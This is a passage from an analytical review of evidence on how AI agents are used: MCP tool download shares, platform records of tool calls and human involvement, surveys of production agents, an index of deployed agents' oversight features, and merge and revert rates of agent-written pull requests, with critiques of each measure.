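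General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period. Their share of published servers stayed at about 21%, so the change was in what people downloaded. Stein reports that 94% of general-purpose downloads involved action tools (the figure is 95% in the blog post), while 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow-purpose. The paper concludes that consequential actions now tend to happen in the least controlled environments, such as the open web, and less often through interfaces that restrict what an agent can do.

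However, the general-purpose share rose by only 9 percentage points, while the action share rose by 38. Browser and computer control can be the main cause only if the general-purpose tools themselves changed, which they probably did. At the start, general-purpose tools had 41% of downloads and action tools had 27%. If both shares weight downloads in the same way, at least 14 points of the general-purpose downloads were for reading or reasoning tools, such as web search. By the end, general-purpose action tools had up to 47% of downloads (94% of 50%), compared with at most 27% at the start. They could therefore have contributed 20 points or more of the rise, which fits Stein's account. This estimate is rough because the 94% may include every server with at least one action tool, even if most of its tools only read.

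Browser use is harder to interpret because a click counts as an action whether it places an order or opens the second page of search results. In *MCP in Practice*, a policy brief on the most popular servers, Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues (2025) point out that many online services have no usable API (an interface through which programs can request data) or restrict access to it. Developers then let an agent browse the website, even when it needs only a small piece of data.

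Some of the rise from 27% to 65% may come from agents reading the same information with different tools. For example, an agent that used to look up train times through an API might now find them by clicking through the railway's website. In Stein's scheme, this is a move from a narrow-purpose perception tool to a general-purpose action tool, although the agent still only reads a timetable. The move matters for safety, because an agent that can click through the website can also click "buy", but it isn't evidence that agents change more things than before.

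### From installs to shares

The downloads come from two public registries of software packages, npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Developers commonly use these registries to distribute servers that run on the user's machine. Stein could match 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to packages in the registries. The matched servers offer 42,498 tools, about a quarter of the total.

A package contains a whole server, so a registry cannot record which of the server's tools an agent calls. Stein counts each install as one use of every tool on the server, which gives servers with many tools more weight.

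An invented example shows how much this can matter. Server A has 18 action tools and 2 perception tools, server B has 2 perception tools, and people install each of them a million times. Stein's method counts 18 million uses of action tools and 4 million uses of perception tools. Suppose instead that each install leads to a single call, and that these calls are spread evenly over the server's tools:

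| | Action uses | Perception uses | Action share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every install uses every tool | 18 million | 4 million | 82% |
| Every install leads to one call | 0.9 million | 1.1 million | 45% |

In general terms, let *d* be a server's downloads, *n* the number of its tools and *a* the number of its action tools. The two shares, added up over all servers, are:

```text
Every install uses every tool:    sum of (d × a)      divided by   sum of (d × n)
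Every install leads to one call:  sum of (d × a / n)  divided by   sum of d
```

The results are the same if all servers have the same number of tools. Stein's method gives the higher figure when servers with more tools also have a higher proportion of action tools, and the lower figure when they have a lower proportion.

Real servers differ greatly in size. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 npm packages at random from the official MCP registry and tried to start each one. The 195 servers that started had a median of 8 tools, and the largest had 300. On Stein's assumption, one install of the largest server counts as much as 37 installs of the median one.

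A method can misstate the share and still measure its change over time correctly. Suppose that a year earlier server A had only 100,000 installs and server B already had a million. Both methods would then show a rise of 37 percentage points, from 45% to 82% with Stein's method and from 8% to 45% when counting one call per install.

But the two methods can also disagree about the direction of change. Suppose server B still has a million installs, and a million other users switch from a server with a single action tool to one with 10 action and 10 perception tools. The action share rises from 33% to 45% by Stein's method and falls from 50% to 25% by the other. Such a shift is conceivable in practice, since a browser server may well have more tools than a server built for one task. Stein doesn't report the action share without the weighting, although the same data would allow it.

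The weighting makes little difference to the share of IT tools in the paper, which is 90% of downloads when each install counts once and 94% when each install counts once for every tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the weighting may affect the split between reading and acting more, because a single server often has tools for both.

Neither formula measures what an agent does after installation. If one server provided both of the shop's tools, `get_customer` and `update_customer_address`, both formulas would give an action share of 50%. But customers may ask twenty delivery questions for every address change. The agent would then look up 21 records and change one, so less than 5% of its calls would be actions.

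Another distortion probably makes the rise look smaller than it was. For servers created before October 2025, Stein applied the list of tools from 1 October 2025 to the earlier months as well. A server that could only read in January 2025 and gained action tools that summer therefore counts as having offered them from the beginning.

### What counts as a download

The old npm blog post *numeric precision matters* explains that a download is any successful request for a package file. The count includes requests from build servers (machines that automatically assemble and test software), mirrors that keep copies of the registry, and robots that fetch every package for analysis.

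Bots that download every package add roughly the same number of downloads to each. They hardly affect a server with a million downloads, but they could account for most of the downloads of an obscure one. Build servers are a bigger concern for the most downloaded packages. Programmers often test websites with automated browsers, and many teams run these tests on a fresh virtual machine each time. If a team's tests include an agent with the Playwright server, every run may add a download, and a busy team could add hundreds in a day. This would inflate the counts for the tools that drove the rise, and Stein's data can't distinguish these installs from those of a person trying a browser agent for the first time.

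Afsar's experiment shows how packages can be downloaded without being used. Afsar fetched the packages through npm and requested a list of tools from each server that started, but had no task for any of them. Each fetch still meets npm's definition of a download. A package can also have downloads without working. In the experiment, 150 of the 400 servers failed at the opening exchange of messages, and another 53 needed credentials that Afsar did not supply. Some of the failures may have been temporary, since Afsar tried each server only once.

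Download counts can also be too low, because a computer that has stored a copy of a package may not need to download it again, however often the agent uses it. One install may lead to ten thousand calls on an accountant's laptop but none on a test machine. Stein accepts much of this, and cautions that the data might mostly show which tools developers try out, rather than those companies use routinely. Yet the paper often calls downloads "usage", including in its abstract, and readers who see only the headline will probably take the 65% for a share of what agents do.

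### Servers without downloads

Users don't install a package when they connect to a remote server or switch on a ready-made connector in Claude's web application, so npm and PyPI download counts don't include these connections.

This gap has probably widened since Stein's data ended. Afsar recorded the whole official registry on 14 July and 22 August 2026. In those 39 days it grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers. The share of servers available only as packages fell from 50.4% to 43.6%, while the share available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7%. Afsar rightly declines to call two snapshots a trend. Still, download counts leave out the remote-only servers, and half of the registry is a large omission even if nobody knows what share of use goes through them.

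Leaving out remote servers probably makes browser and computer control look more important than it is. A tool that moves the mouse on someone's computer normally has to run on that computer. A company that lets agents read or change records in its own online service can host the server itself, and has good reason to, because it can then update the server without asking users to install anything. Many of the missing tools are therefore likely to be narrow-purpose. It is unclear whether they mostly read or mostly act.

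Another omission has the opposite effect. Download counts leave out much of what agents change in code, because coding agents such as Claude Code come with their own tools for editing files and running commands, which users don't download as MCP servers.

### Labels on a few popular servers

Human validators agreed with the language model in 81% of cases on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts. The claim about browser and computer control also depends on a finer label for the kind of action. When validators and the model agreed on the class, they agreed on the finer label in 85% of cases, so they agreed on both for about 69% of tools. This agreement is high enough to identify a large change, but too low to show how many points of the rise came from each kind of action.

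Validators checked random samples of published tools, but downloads are concentrated in a few servers. On npm, 13 servers account for 79.3% of downloads among the servers that Stein matched. On PyPI, the top 13 account for 42.9%. A model could label 99% of published tools correctly and still get the download share badly wrong if its errors fell on two or three of these servers. Stein acknowledges this weakness. One person could fix it in a few days by labeling the tools of these 26 servers by hand and publishing the labels.

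The concentration of downloads also limits what the rise can show about agents in general. If most npm downloads go to 13 servers, the success of a few products may explain a change in the action share. The 65% then mainly reflects which servers became popular among people who install packages, and is little evidence about agents in hospitals, banks or government offices.

### Where the downloads come from

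The PyPI registry records the country of the requesting machine's IP address for some downloads. Stein had this data for 528 servers with action tools, from November 2024 to October 2025. About half of these downloads came from the United States, 20% from Western Europe, 5% each from China and Singapore, and 2.3% from South Korea.

These shares are rough. The paper's conclusion gives 57% for the United States, not 50%, and the paper gives the sample size as 11.91 million downloads in one place and 6.73 million in another. A comparison with other studies puts China at 11%, which may be higher because it covers tools of all classes.

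An IP address also shows where a machine is, which may not be where its user is. A download by a programmer in Nairobi who works on a rented server in Virginia counts as American. Stein notes that PyPI has mainly Western users. There are no country figures for npm, which hosts the Playwright server, so the data don't show where people use this server, the best-known of the browser tools behind the rise.

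### Independent measures of use

Some registries count uses themselves, and these counts can be used to check download figures. Stein compared the downloads with figures from Smithery, which also supplied some of the servers. Smithery counts uses of servers through its own software, including servers that run remotely. According to the paper's main text, IT tools account for 80% of uses on Smithery and 90% of downloads on npm and PyPI. Stein concludes that the downloads are slightly biased towards developers.

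The bias looks larger in the appendix, where IT accounts for 65% of Smithery's uses if each use of a server counts once, and 75% if each use counts once for every tool on the server. Neither figure matches the 80% in the text. The 90% should be compared with the 65%, because it also counts each install once. The gap between them is 25 points.

The appendix also contains a real case of the distortion in the invented example. Scientific research accounts for 23% of Smithery's uses when counted by server but only 6% when counted by tool, while business management rises from 7% to 15%. The widely used science servers evidently have few tools each, so multiplying by the number of tools shrinks their share. Weighting that cuts one field's share to about a quarter of its size could plausibly change the action share a good deal too.

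The Smithery comparison is about fields of work and can't test the central finding. Smithery's figures are totals for January to August 2025, with no monthly breakdown, so they can't show whether action tools' share grew.

GitHub stars are another measure. In 2025, Rosenblat and colleagues took 2,874 servers from a directory called PulseMCP and had a language model sort them into 15 categories. They checked by hand the top 50 servers, which together had about 70% of the stars. Computer and web automation had 24.8% of all stars, software engineering had 24.7%, and database and search tools had 23.1%. The top ten servers had 45.7% of the stars. Two of these ten, Browser Use (61,000 stars) and Playwright (18,425), control browsers.

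This agrees with Stein that browser control is popular and that popularity is concentrated in a few MCP servers. The agreement adds some support because the build servers and bots that inflate download counts don't normally give stars. But a star goes to a whole repository, which may contain much more than an MCP server.

Rosenblat and colleagues also found that in all but two categories, the most popular servers both read and write, and almost none only write. The exceptions are "finance" and "database and search", where read-only servers are common. The brief infers from the popularity of servers that do both that developers want agents to act. That is a fair inference about the abilities developers want, but it doesn't show how often their agents write, since a server that does both may be used nearly always for reading.

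A more promising measure comes from the configuration files in which software projects list the servers they use. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) searched public repositories for these files and found 9,200 entries, 5,975 of which they could match to known servers. An entry is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than a download is, because someone has set the server up for a particular project. It also counts only once, no matter how many new machines later install the package.

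Like downloads, these entries don't record calls, and Tounoussi and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of use. They haven't yet tested how accurately their program matches entries to servers, and they cover only public projects, which again favours programmers. Their dataset doesn't label tools as reading or acting, but someone could combine it with Stein's labels to calculate the action share among the servers that projects have set up. If that share were also close to 65%, automated installs would be a much less likely explanation for the figure.

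None of these alternatives tracks the action share over time, so the rise from 27% to 65% still depends on a single series of downloads. The institute's public dashboard, like the paper, ends in February 2026, and no later edition appears to be available. An update would need to cover more than npm and PyPI, because remote servers have become more common in the official registry and the July 2026 version of MCP makes them easier to run at scale. A count based only on those two sources would probably miss more today than it did in February.

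## What platform records and surveys show about agents at work

Download counts don't measure what happens after a tool is installed. The company that runs the model can see more, because each tool call passes through its computers along with the text that led to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Miles McCain and colleagues, uses such records to examine what agents do. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

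These figures sound reassuring, but they depend on what the team counted and who did the judging.

### How Anthropic classified a million tool calls

The team drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service that lets other companies build Claude into their own products. Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session, so it analysed each call separately. Claude read each call with its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. It classified the field of work, judged whether a person was involved, whether there were safeguards and whether the action could be undone, and scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

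Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading customers' data themselves, so they checked Claude's judgements on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, when an agent's job is to moderate messages, its transcript may contain a message from a person who isn't directing it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where the API can't show it.

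"Involved in some way" is also a loose criterion. If an employee of the shop types "correct this customer's address" and never sees the resulting database command, Claude could well classify her as involved. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

The 0.8% is a share of calls, and a task can take many calls. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. If an agent makes 99 calls to investigate each complaint and then sends one email, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every task it completes includes an irreversible action. Claude also had to judge reversibility from the conversation, which may not include enough information to tell whether the shop keeps a backup of its old addresses.

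The risk scores are even rougher. Claude gave an average of 4.4 to a group of calls that retrieved patients' medical records, and 2.2 to a group that traded cryptocurrency autonomously for profit. The scores at least reflect the fact that reading can be dangerous. But Anthropic can't tell whether the trades took place or were simulated, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests. It also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a rare but dangerous use would not appear.

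### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. The share was over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions became more common too, from 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

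Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the data allow other readings. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in mid-February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start. Users also sometimes interrupt when nothing has gone wrong. In 32% of cases the user wanted to add technical context or correct Claude, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

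Claude also stops work on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic recommends that regulators not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily improving safety. The advice may be right, but Anthropic sells the product that such a rule would slow down. A Claude model also produced the classifications, and outsiders can't check them against the private records. To its credit, Anthropic published the main known error, which makes human involvement look more common than it is.

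Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The study adds more recent data on Claude Code but does not update the API sample, so the 73% and 0.8% figures still describe the winter of 2025–26.

### Programming on three platforms

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from more than 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by employees of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed the service's records of over 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. It reports that programming grew from roughly 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% in November.

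The endpoint is close to Anthropic's figure of nearly half. The starting point is doubtful because, according to the paper's methods section, consistent task-type labels only became available in May 2025. OpenRouter also classified only about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount, and its classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Most of the analyses leave out prompts that fit no category, which raises the shares of the remaining categories.

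Much of this traffic doesn't come from agents at work. Role-play, such as interactive fiction and game characters, made up more than half of the tokens for models whose weights are public. Aubakirova and colleagues find that a growing share of all tokens came from requests that ended in a tool call, but they show this only in a chart and don't say what the tools did.

Records from Perplexity, an AI search company, look quite different. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied use of the agent built into Perplexity's Comet browser from July to October 2025. They counted a query only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application, such as an email account, so a web search alone did not count. They classified all qualifying queries from a random sample of 100,000 users of the agent.

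Productivity accounted for 36% of the queries, learning and research for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. Help with courses alone made up 13%. Programming, one of nine subtopics under productivity, isn't on the paper's list of subtopics with more than 5% of queries. On a test set of 1,000 queries, the classifier's labels matched the reference labels for 89% of topics and 83% of subtopics.

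| | Claude API | OpenRouter | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | November 2024 to November 2025 | July to October 2025 |
| Unit | Tool calls | Tokens | Queries on which the agent acted |
| Main users | Developers and their customers | Developers and their customers | Individuals using a browser |
| Programming | Nearly 50% | Over 50% at the end | Not listed among subtopics above 5% |

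People in digital technology jobs made 30% of Comet's agent queries, and software engineers alone made 15%, so a lack of programmers doesn't explain the difference. They apparently use the browser agent for tasks other than coding, presumably because they have better tools for writing code. Yang and colleagues also excluded business accounts, and 55% of the queries were for personal purposes. University students worldwide gained access in September, and the study ended in October, so the large share of coursework is partly due to timing.

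The unit of measurement matters as well. A programming agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again, and each request may carry a long stretch of code. Programming prompts on OpenRouter were three to four times as long as general ones. Suppose a platform handles 20 programming tasks with 30 tool calls each, and 80 other tasks with 6 calls each. Suppose also that a programming call uses 20,000 tokens and any other call 5,000:

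| Unit | Programming | Everything else | Programming's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Tool calls | 600 | 480 | 56% |
| Tokens | 12 million | 2.4 million | 83% |

These numbers are invented, but Anthropic acknowledges the same problem in its own sample, where software projects with many repeated edits count for more than work that takes a few calls. Programming may therefore be half of what agents do on these services and still be a much smaller share of what people ask them to do.

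### Ten steps before a person intervenes

Records from a model provider contain little information about why companies restrict their agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked the people who build the agents. They interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and received 306 responses to an online survey. For the main analysis, they kept 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot phase.

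Pan and colleagues' best-known finding is that 68% of these systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Every question was optional, and only 60 respondents answered this one, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. The limit is "at most 10" steps in the abstract but "fewer than 10" in the body of the paper. The 60 systems were not a random sample, because Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events, an online course and their professional networks. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

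The interviews make the finding more credible because they explain the agents' limits. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had set the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need and then identifies risks. It completes each step on its own but can't change the sequence. Another agent investigates faults in a company's systems and writes reports for engineers, but isn't allowed to modify anything. Some teams whose agents can make changes have them work in an isolated environment, where automatic checks run before any change reaches the real system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent also worked in isolation.

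An agent can do serious damage in a single step, since one faulty SQL command can overwrite every address in a shop's database. Read-only permissions and isolated environments, which the interviewed teams describe, protect against such an error better than a limit of ten steps.

Later evidence suggests that agents now work longer on their own, at least in some products. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it then fell somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

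Perplexity's newer agent, Computer, provides a stronger sign of change. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions that began with almost identical queries in Computer and in Perplexity's ordinary search product. Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. These figures measure time rather than steps, and one session can include several queries, but an agent that works for 26 minutes probably takes far more than ten steps. Because the comparison is with a search product rather than an earlier agent, it cannot show how quickly autonomy has grown.

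There is less evidence from inside companies. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) describes how the finance software company Zafin used its own agent system on two of its codebases. On average, people intervened 2.9 times per request, and each request took 7.8 cycles of work by the system or a person. A cycle may contain many tool calls, so cycles can't be converted into Pan's steps, but the interventions show that people were still correcting and redirecting the work.

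*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a survey of eleven teams in one software organisation, shows that staff can be unsure whether their agents act unsupervised. On one form, 32 of 33 respondents selected at least one action that their agent could take, such as editing files or running commands. On another form, ten people answered a question about human control: one said that their agent acted unsupervised, three said that actions needed approval, two said that the agent did not execute actions, and four were unsure. The numbers are small, but if users don't know whether their agent acts unsupervised, surveys that ask them will contain a good deal of guesswork.

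The ten-step finding is therefore probably out of date for coding agents and general-purpose products such as Computer, but it may still hold for agents that companies build for their own processes. Repeating the survey with the same questions would give better evidence than any of these comparisons.

People could also give agents more autonomy without any improvement in the models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic contrasts this with the much shorter turns in Claude Code and concludes that people allow models less autonomy than the models can handle. It also warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's describes how difficult a task is for a person and the other measures how long Claude runs. A 50% success rate would also be a poor reason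 to give an agent unsupervised access to a customer database.

### What deployed products can do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents available at the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with the developers but no tests of the agents. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five work mainly in a browser or on a device, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses set up their own agents.

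The Index includes only agents with write access, so all 30 can change something, and it cannot show whether such agents are becoming more common. Eight of the thirteen business platforms update customer records and similar data, all five browser agents click and type on web pages, and four products edit files and run terminal commands. Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP.

Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy on a five-level scale, from a user who directs every decision to a user who only observes. Ordinary chat products mostly sit in the lower half. Browser agents reach the top two levels, and some, including Comet, offer no easy way to step in before the agent finishes. Business platforms often move up the scale after setup. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but a business can set them to start automatically when data change and to run without approval. A new email,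 for example, can then trigger a series of actions that nobody requested at that moment.

Approval rules vary by product. Three command-line agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. The researchers found no such option for four products that run autonomously, and some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once.

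Developers disclose much less about safety than about features. The Index has eight safety fields for each of its 30 agents, and 135 of the 240 fields have no public information. The share without public information is highest for business platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). Developers have published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four agents have a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model behind it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

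A company with an empty field may have done testing and kept the results private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies made substantive comments. But a business choosing an agent has the same public information as the researchers, and that information is least complete for the products with access to the business's customer records.

### How these sources compare with the downloads

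Platform records, like the download data, suggest that software work is a major use of agents. IT tools had 90% of the downloads that Stein counted, and programming accounts for about half of the activity on the Claude API and OpenRouter. The 90% is higher partly because Stein's IT category also includes search, file and security tools. The two platforms may share some traffic, which weakens their agreement as confirmation. For most of the period, Claude models received over 60% of the money that OpenRouter's users spent on programming.

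Much of the rise of action tools in downloads came from tools that control a browser, but many of these may well be used to read. Three of the five most common tasks for Comet's agent were searching for products, searching for research information, and summarising or analysing research. In these tasks, the agent controlled the browser in order to read.

The 65% download share of action tools is consistent with Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, because most changes can be undone. An agent can often reverse an edit to a file, for example. Stein's scheme counts such an edit as an action, while Anthropic's result groups it with harmless lookups in the remaining 99.2%. The published figures from Anthropic, OpenRouter and Comet don't include the share of tool calls that change anything at all, and Stein found little evidence on this in earlier studies of platforms.

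The sources disagree about how much agents are used in finance. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 44% of deployed systems served finance and banking, nearly as many as technology. Only about 5% of the tools in Stein's catalogue belonged to business and financial occupations, and finance made up no more than a few percent of Anthropic's tool calls. The survey probably overstates finance. Respondents could select several fields for one system, which raises all the percentages. Some of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the team recruited partly through professional networks. The catalogues probably understate finance, because public catalogues and downloads miss any private tools that banks build.

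The sources also differ on how freely agents act. Stein concludes from the downloads that consequential actions increasingly happen in open environments such as the web, while the teams in Pan's study describe fixed workflows and restricted permissions. Both can be true, because people who install browser tools on their own computers are a different group from those who build agents for insurers.

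These sources can't be combined into a picture of all agents, because they count different things (calls, tokens, queries, systems and products) and nobody knows how much they overlap. Each also leaves out a large group. Anthropic's data cover only its own models, and OpenRouter misses models that people run on their own machines. The Comet study excludes business customers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI's study of its Codex agent, includes individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own staff, but covers only that product. The Index omits internal systems and agents built for a single field. Stein adds that most of the research uses American platforms, with limited evidence from Chinese ones. If a bank runs an agent on its own hardware, with a public model and private tools, the agent will appear in none of these records unless one of its developers answers a survey.

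## What agents leave behind in code, databases and payment systems

A model provider's records contain an agent's requests, but the lasting effects are in the systems that the agent changed. Programmers keep a detailed history of their code, much of it public, so researchers can follow an agent's edit for months. A shop's customer database is private, and a payment record doesn't normally show whether a person or an agent started the payment. The evidence is therefore much better for code than for databases and payments, although mistakes in code are usually the easiest to undo.

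### How an edit becomes part of a program

Suppose the shop's website lets customers save an address without a postcode, and the shop asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version of the code unchanged. It edits a file and records the edit as a commit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes each commit as a reversible change, because the version-control system keeps the earlier text.

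The agent then opens a pull request, which proposes to add its commits to the main version. In many projects this starts automated tests, one of which might check that the website rejects an address without a postcode. A reviewer can read the changed lines, then ask for corrections, reject the proposal or merge the branch into the main version. After a merge, customers still see the old form until somebody releases the new code.

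If a fault turns up after the merge, a programmer can revert the change with a new commit that makes the opposite edit. This gets harder once other people have built on the faulty lines. Version control protects only what someone has committed, so an agent that overwrites a colleague's uncommitted work may destroy it for good. A revert also restores only the code, not the data the faulty code processed. If the agent's fix cut the last line off every new address for a week, the revert prevents further damage but leaves that week's shortened addresses in the database.

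### How much code comes from agents

Agents drafted 17% of new pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, or about 110 million that month, according to @IT's article on GitHub's annual report, *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GitHub counted 7.38 billion commits in September, more than five times the number a year earlier. Merges nearly quadrupled.

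These figures come from GitHub, which sells a coding agent, Copilot. The commit count also looks odd because it more than doubled in a month, to 2.9 billion for August, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026). Millions of programmers don't change their habits that quickly. A small number of very active automated projects, or a change in what GitHub counts, may explain part of the jump.

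Agents are also much less common in some kinds of project. GitHub sorted a sample of public repositories by industry and found the highest share of agent-written pull requests, about 9%, in construction. The share was below 3% in healthcare, agriculture and mining, although more than 40% of the repositories mention AI. The sample leaves out private code and repositories created before 2022, so the 9% and the 40% aren't directly comparable.

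Researchers outside GitHub can count only the agents that leave identifiable traces. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to the autumn of 2025. Searching for the agent's own account name, as most adoption studies do, would have found only 28,154 of these commits, or 3.3%. The rest had a line in the commit message crediting Claude. An earlier snapshot contained Cursor settings files in 28,909 projects but no identifiable Cursor commits.

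The choice between commits and pull requests matters just as much. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with a large collection of pull requests and found that it missed 79% of the Claude Code adopters visible in commits. Commits, in turn, missed almost everyone who used OpenAI's Codex. Most of the evidence on quality comes from studies of pull requests, so it provides little information about Claude Code.

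AI companies publish their own figures for how much of their code AI writes. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites a statement by Google's chief executive that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code by October 2024, and that engineers reviewed and accepted the AI-generated code. Outsiders can't check this figure. It is also two years old and doesn't separate code written by agents from code written with autocomplete, which suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types.

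### Which pull requests people accept

Most studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a dataset by Li et al. (2026). Researchers usually analyse only the 33,596 pull requests that five agents made to projects with more than 100 stars. These date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the results describe products that have changed a great deal since.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared this set with 4,027 pull requests by people in some of the same projects. The first column of percentages below is calculated from Kraishan's counts. The second comes from *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which uses the 7,156 pull requests left after filtering. The last column, also from Kraishan, shows the share with a revert in the 90 days after the merge.

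| Author | Pull requests, full set | Merged, full set | Merged, filtered set | Later revert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 78% | 6.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 68% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 62% | 14.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 75% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 72% | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | – | 11.5% |

Reviewers merged 71% of all the agents' pull requests, but Codex wrote nearly two thirds of them. Without Codex, the figure is 51%. Filtering the data raises Copilot's merge rate by 25 percentage points. One possible reason is that the full set includes pull requests still awaiting a decision.

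The products may also differ in when they open a pull request. If one agent opens it at the start of a task, all its failures are public. If another lets the user review the result first, the user can discard a bad attempt before researchers can see it. The second agent would have a higher acceptance rate even if both wrote equally good code.

A rejected pull request isn't always the agent's fault. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on a sample of 353 rejected pull requests that researchers read by hand. They found a technical failure, such as a failing test, in 126. Another 110 were rejected for process reasons, such as duplicating other work or being only a trial. The remaining 117 contained too little evidence to determine the reason, often because someone had closed them without a comment.

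Acceptance also depends on the task and the project. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found higher rates for documentation and other maintenance than for new features and bug fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 46% of agents' bug fixes and similar repairs were rejected. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make programs run faster. Projects that had merged over 90% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 84% of these attempts, while projects that had merged at most 40% accepted 33%. Some of that gap must come from differences in the work, but maintainers who don't want agents' code will also reject good code.

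Older comparisons mostly favour people. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two. In one, projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. In the other, pull requests made with Claude Code did worse than other pull requests by the same programmers in the same projects. According to GitHub's more recent figures, people merged 83% of agent-drafted pull requests within two weeks in February 2026, compared with about 86% of the rest. By September, the agents' rate had risen to 90%, while the other rate stayed at about 86%. Better agents are an obvious explanation for the different results, but GitHub's figures also cover far more than popular public projects and include people who merge their own agent's work. Less careful reviewing would also raise the rate.

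### Reverts and later changes

A revert is stronger evidence of a mistake than a rejection, because someone accepted the code and later decided to undo it. By Kraishan's measure, Codex's revert rate was about half the human rate, Devin's was somewhat higher than the human rate, and the other three agents' rates did not differ clearly from it.

The measure is rough, however. Kraishan took the file that each pull request changed most and looked for commits to it in the next 90 days whose messages indicated a revert. This method apparently also counts commits that undid somebody else's change to the same file, and it misses cases where a programmer rewrote the agent's code without mentioning a revert. The 11.5% for people is therefore probably not the share of their pull requests that someone undid. Codex's good result may also be partly due to easier work, since users choose which agent gets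 which task.

Kraishan also measured churn, the amount of later work on the code. The formula divides the follow-up commits on the most-changed file by the number of lines in the whole pull request:

```text
churn = 100 × (follow-up commits on the most-changed file) / (lines changed in the pull request)
```

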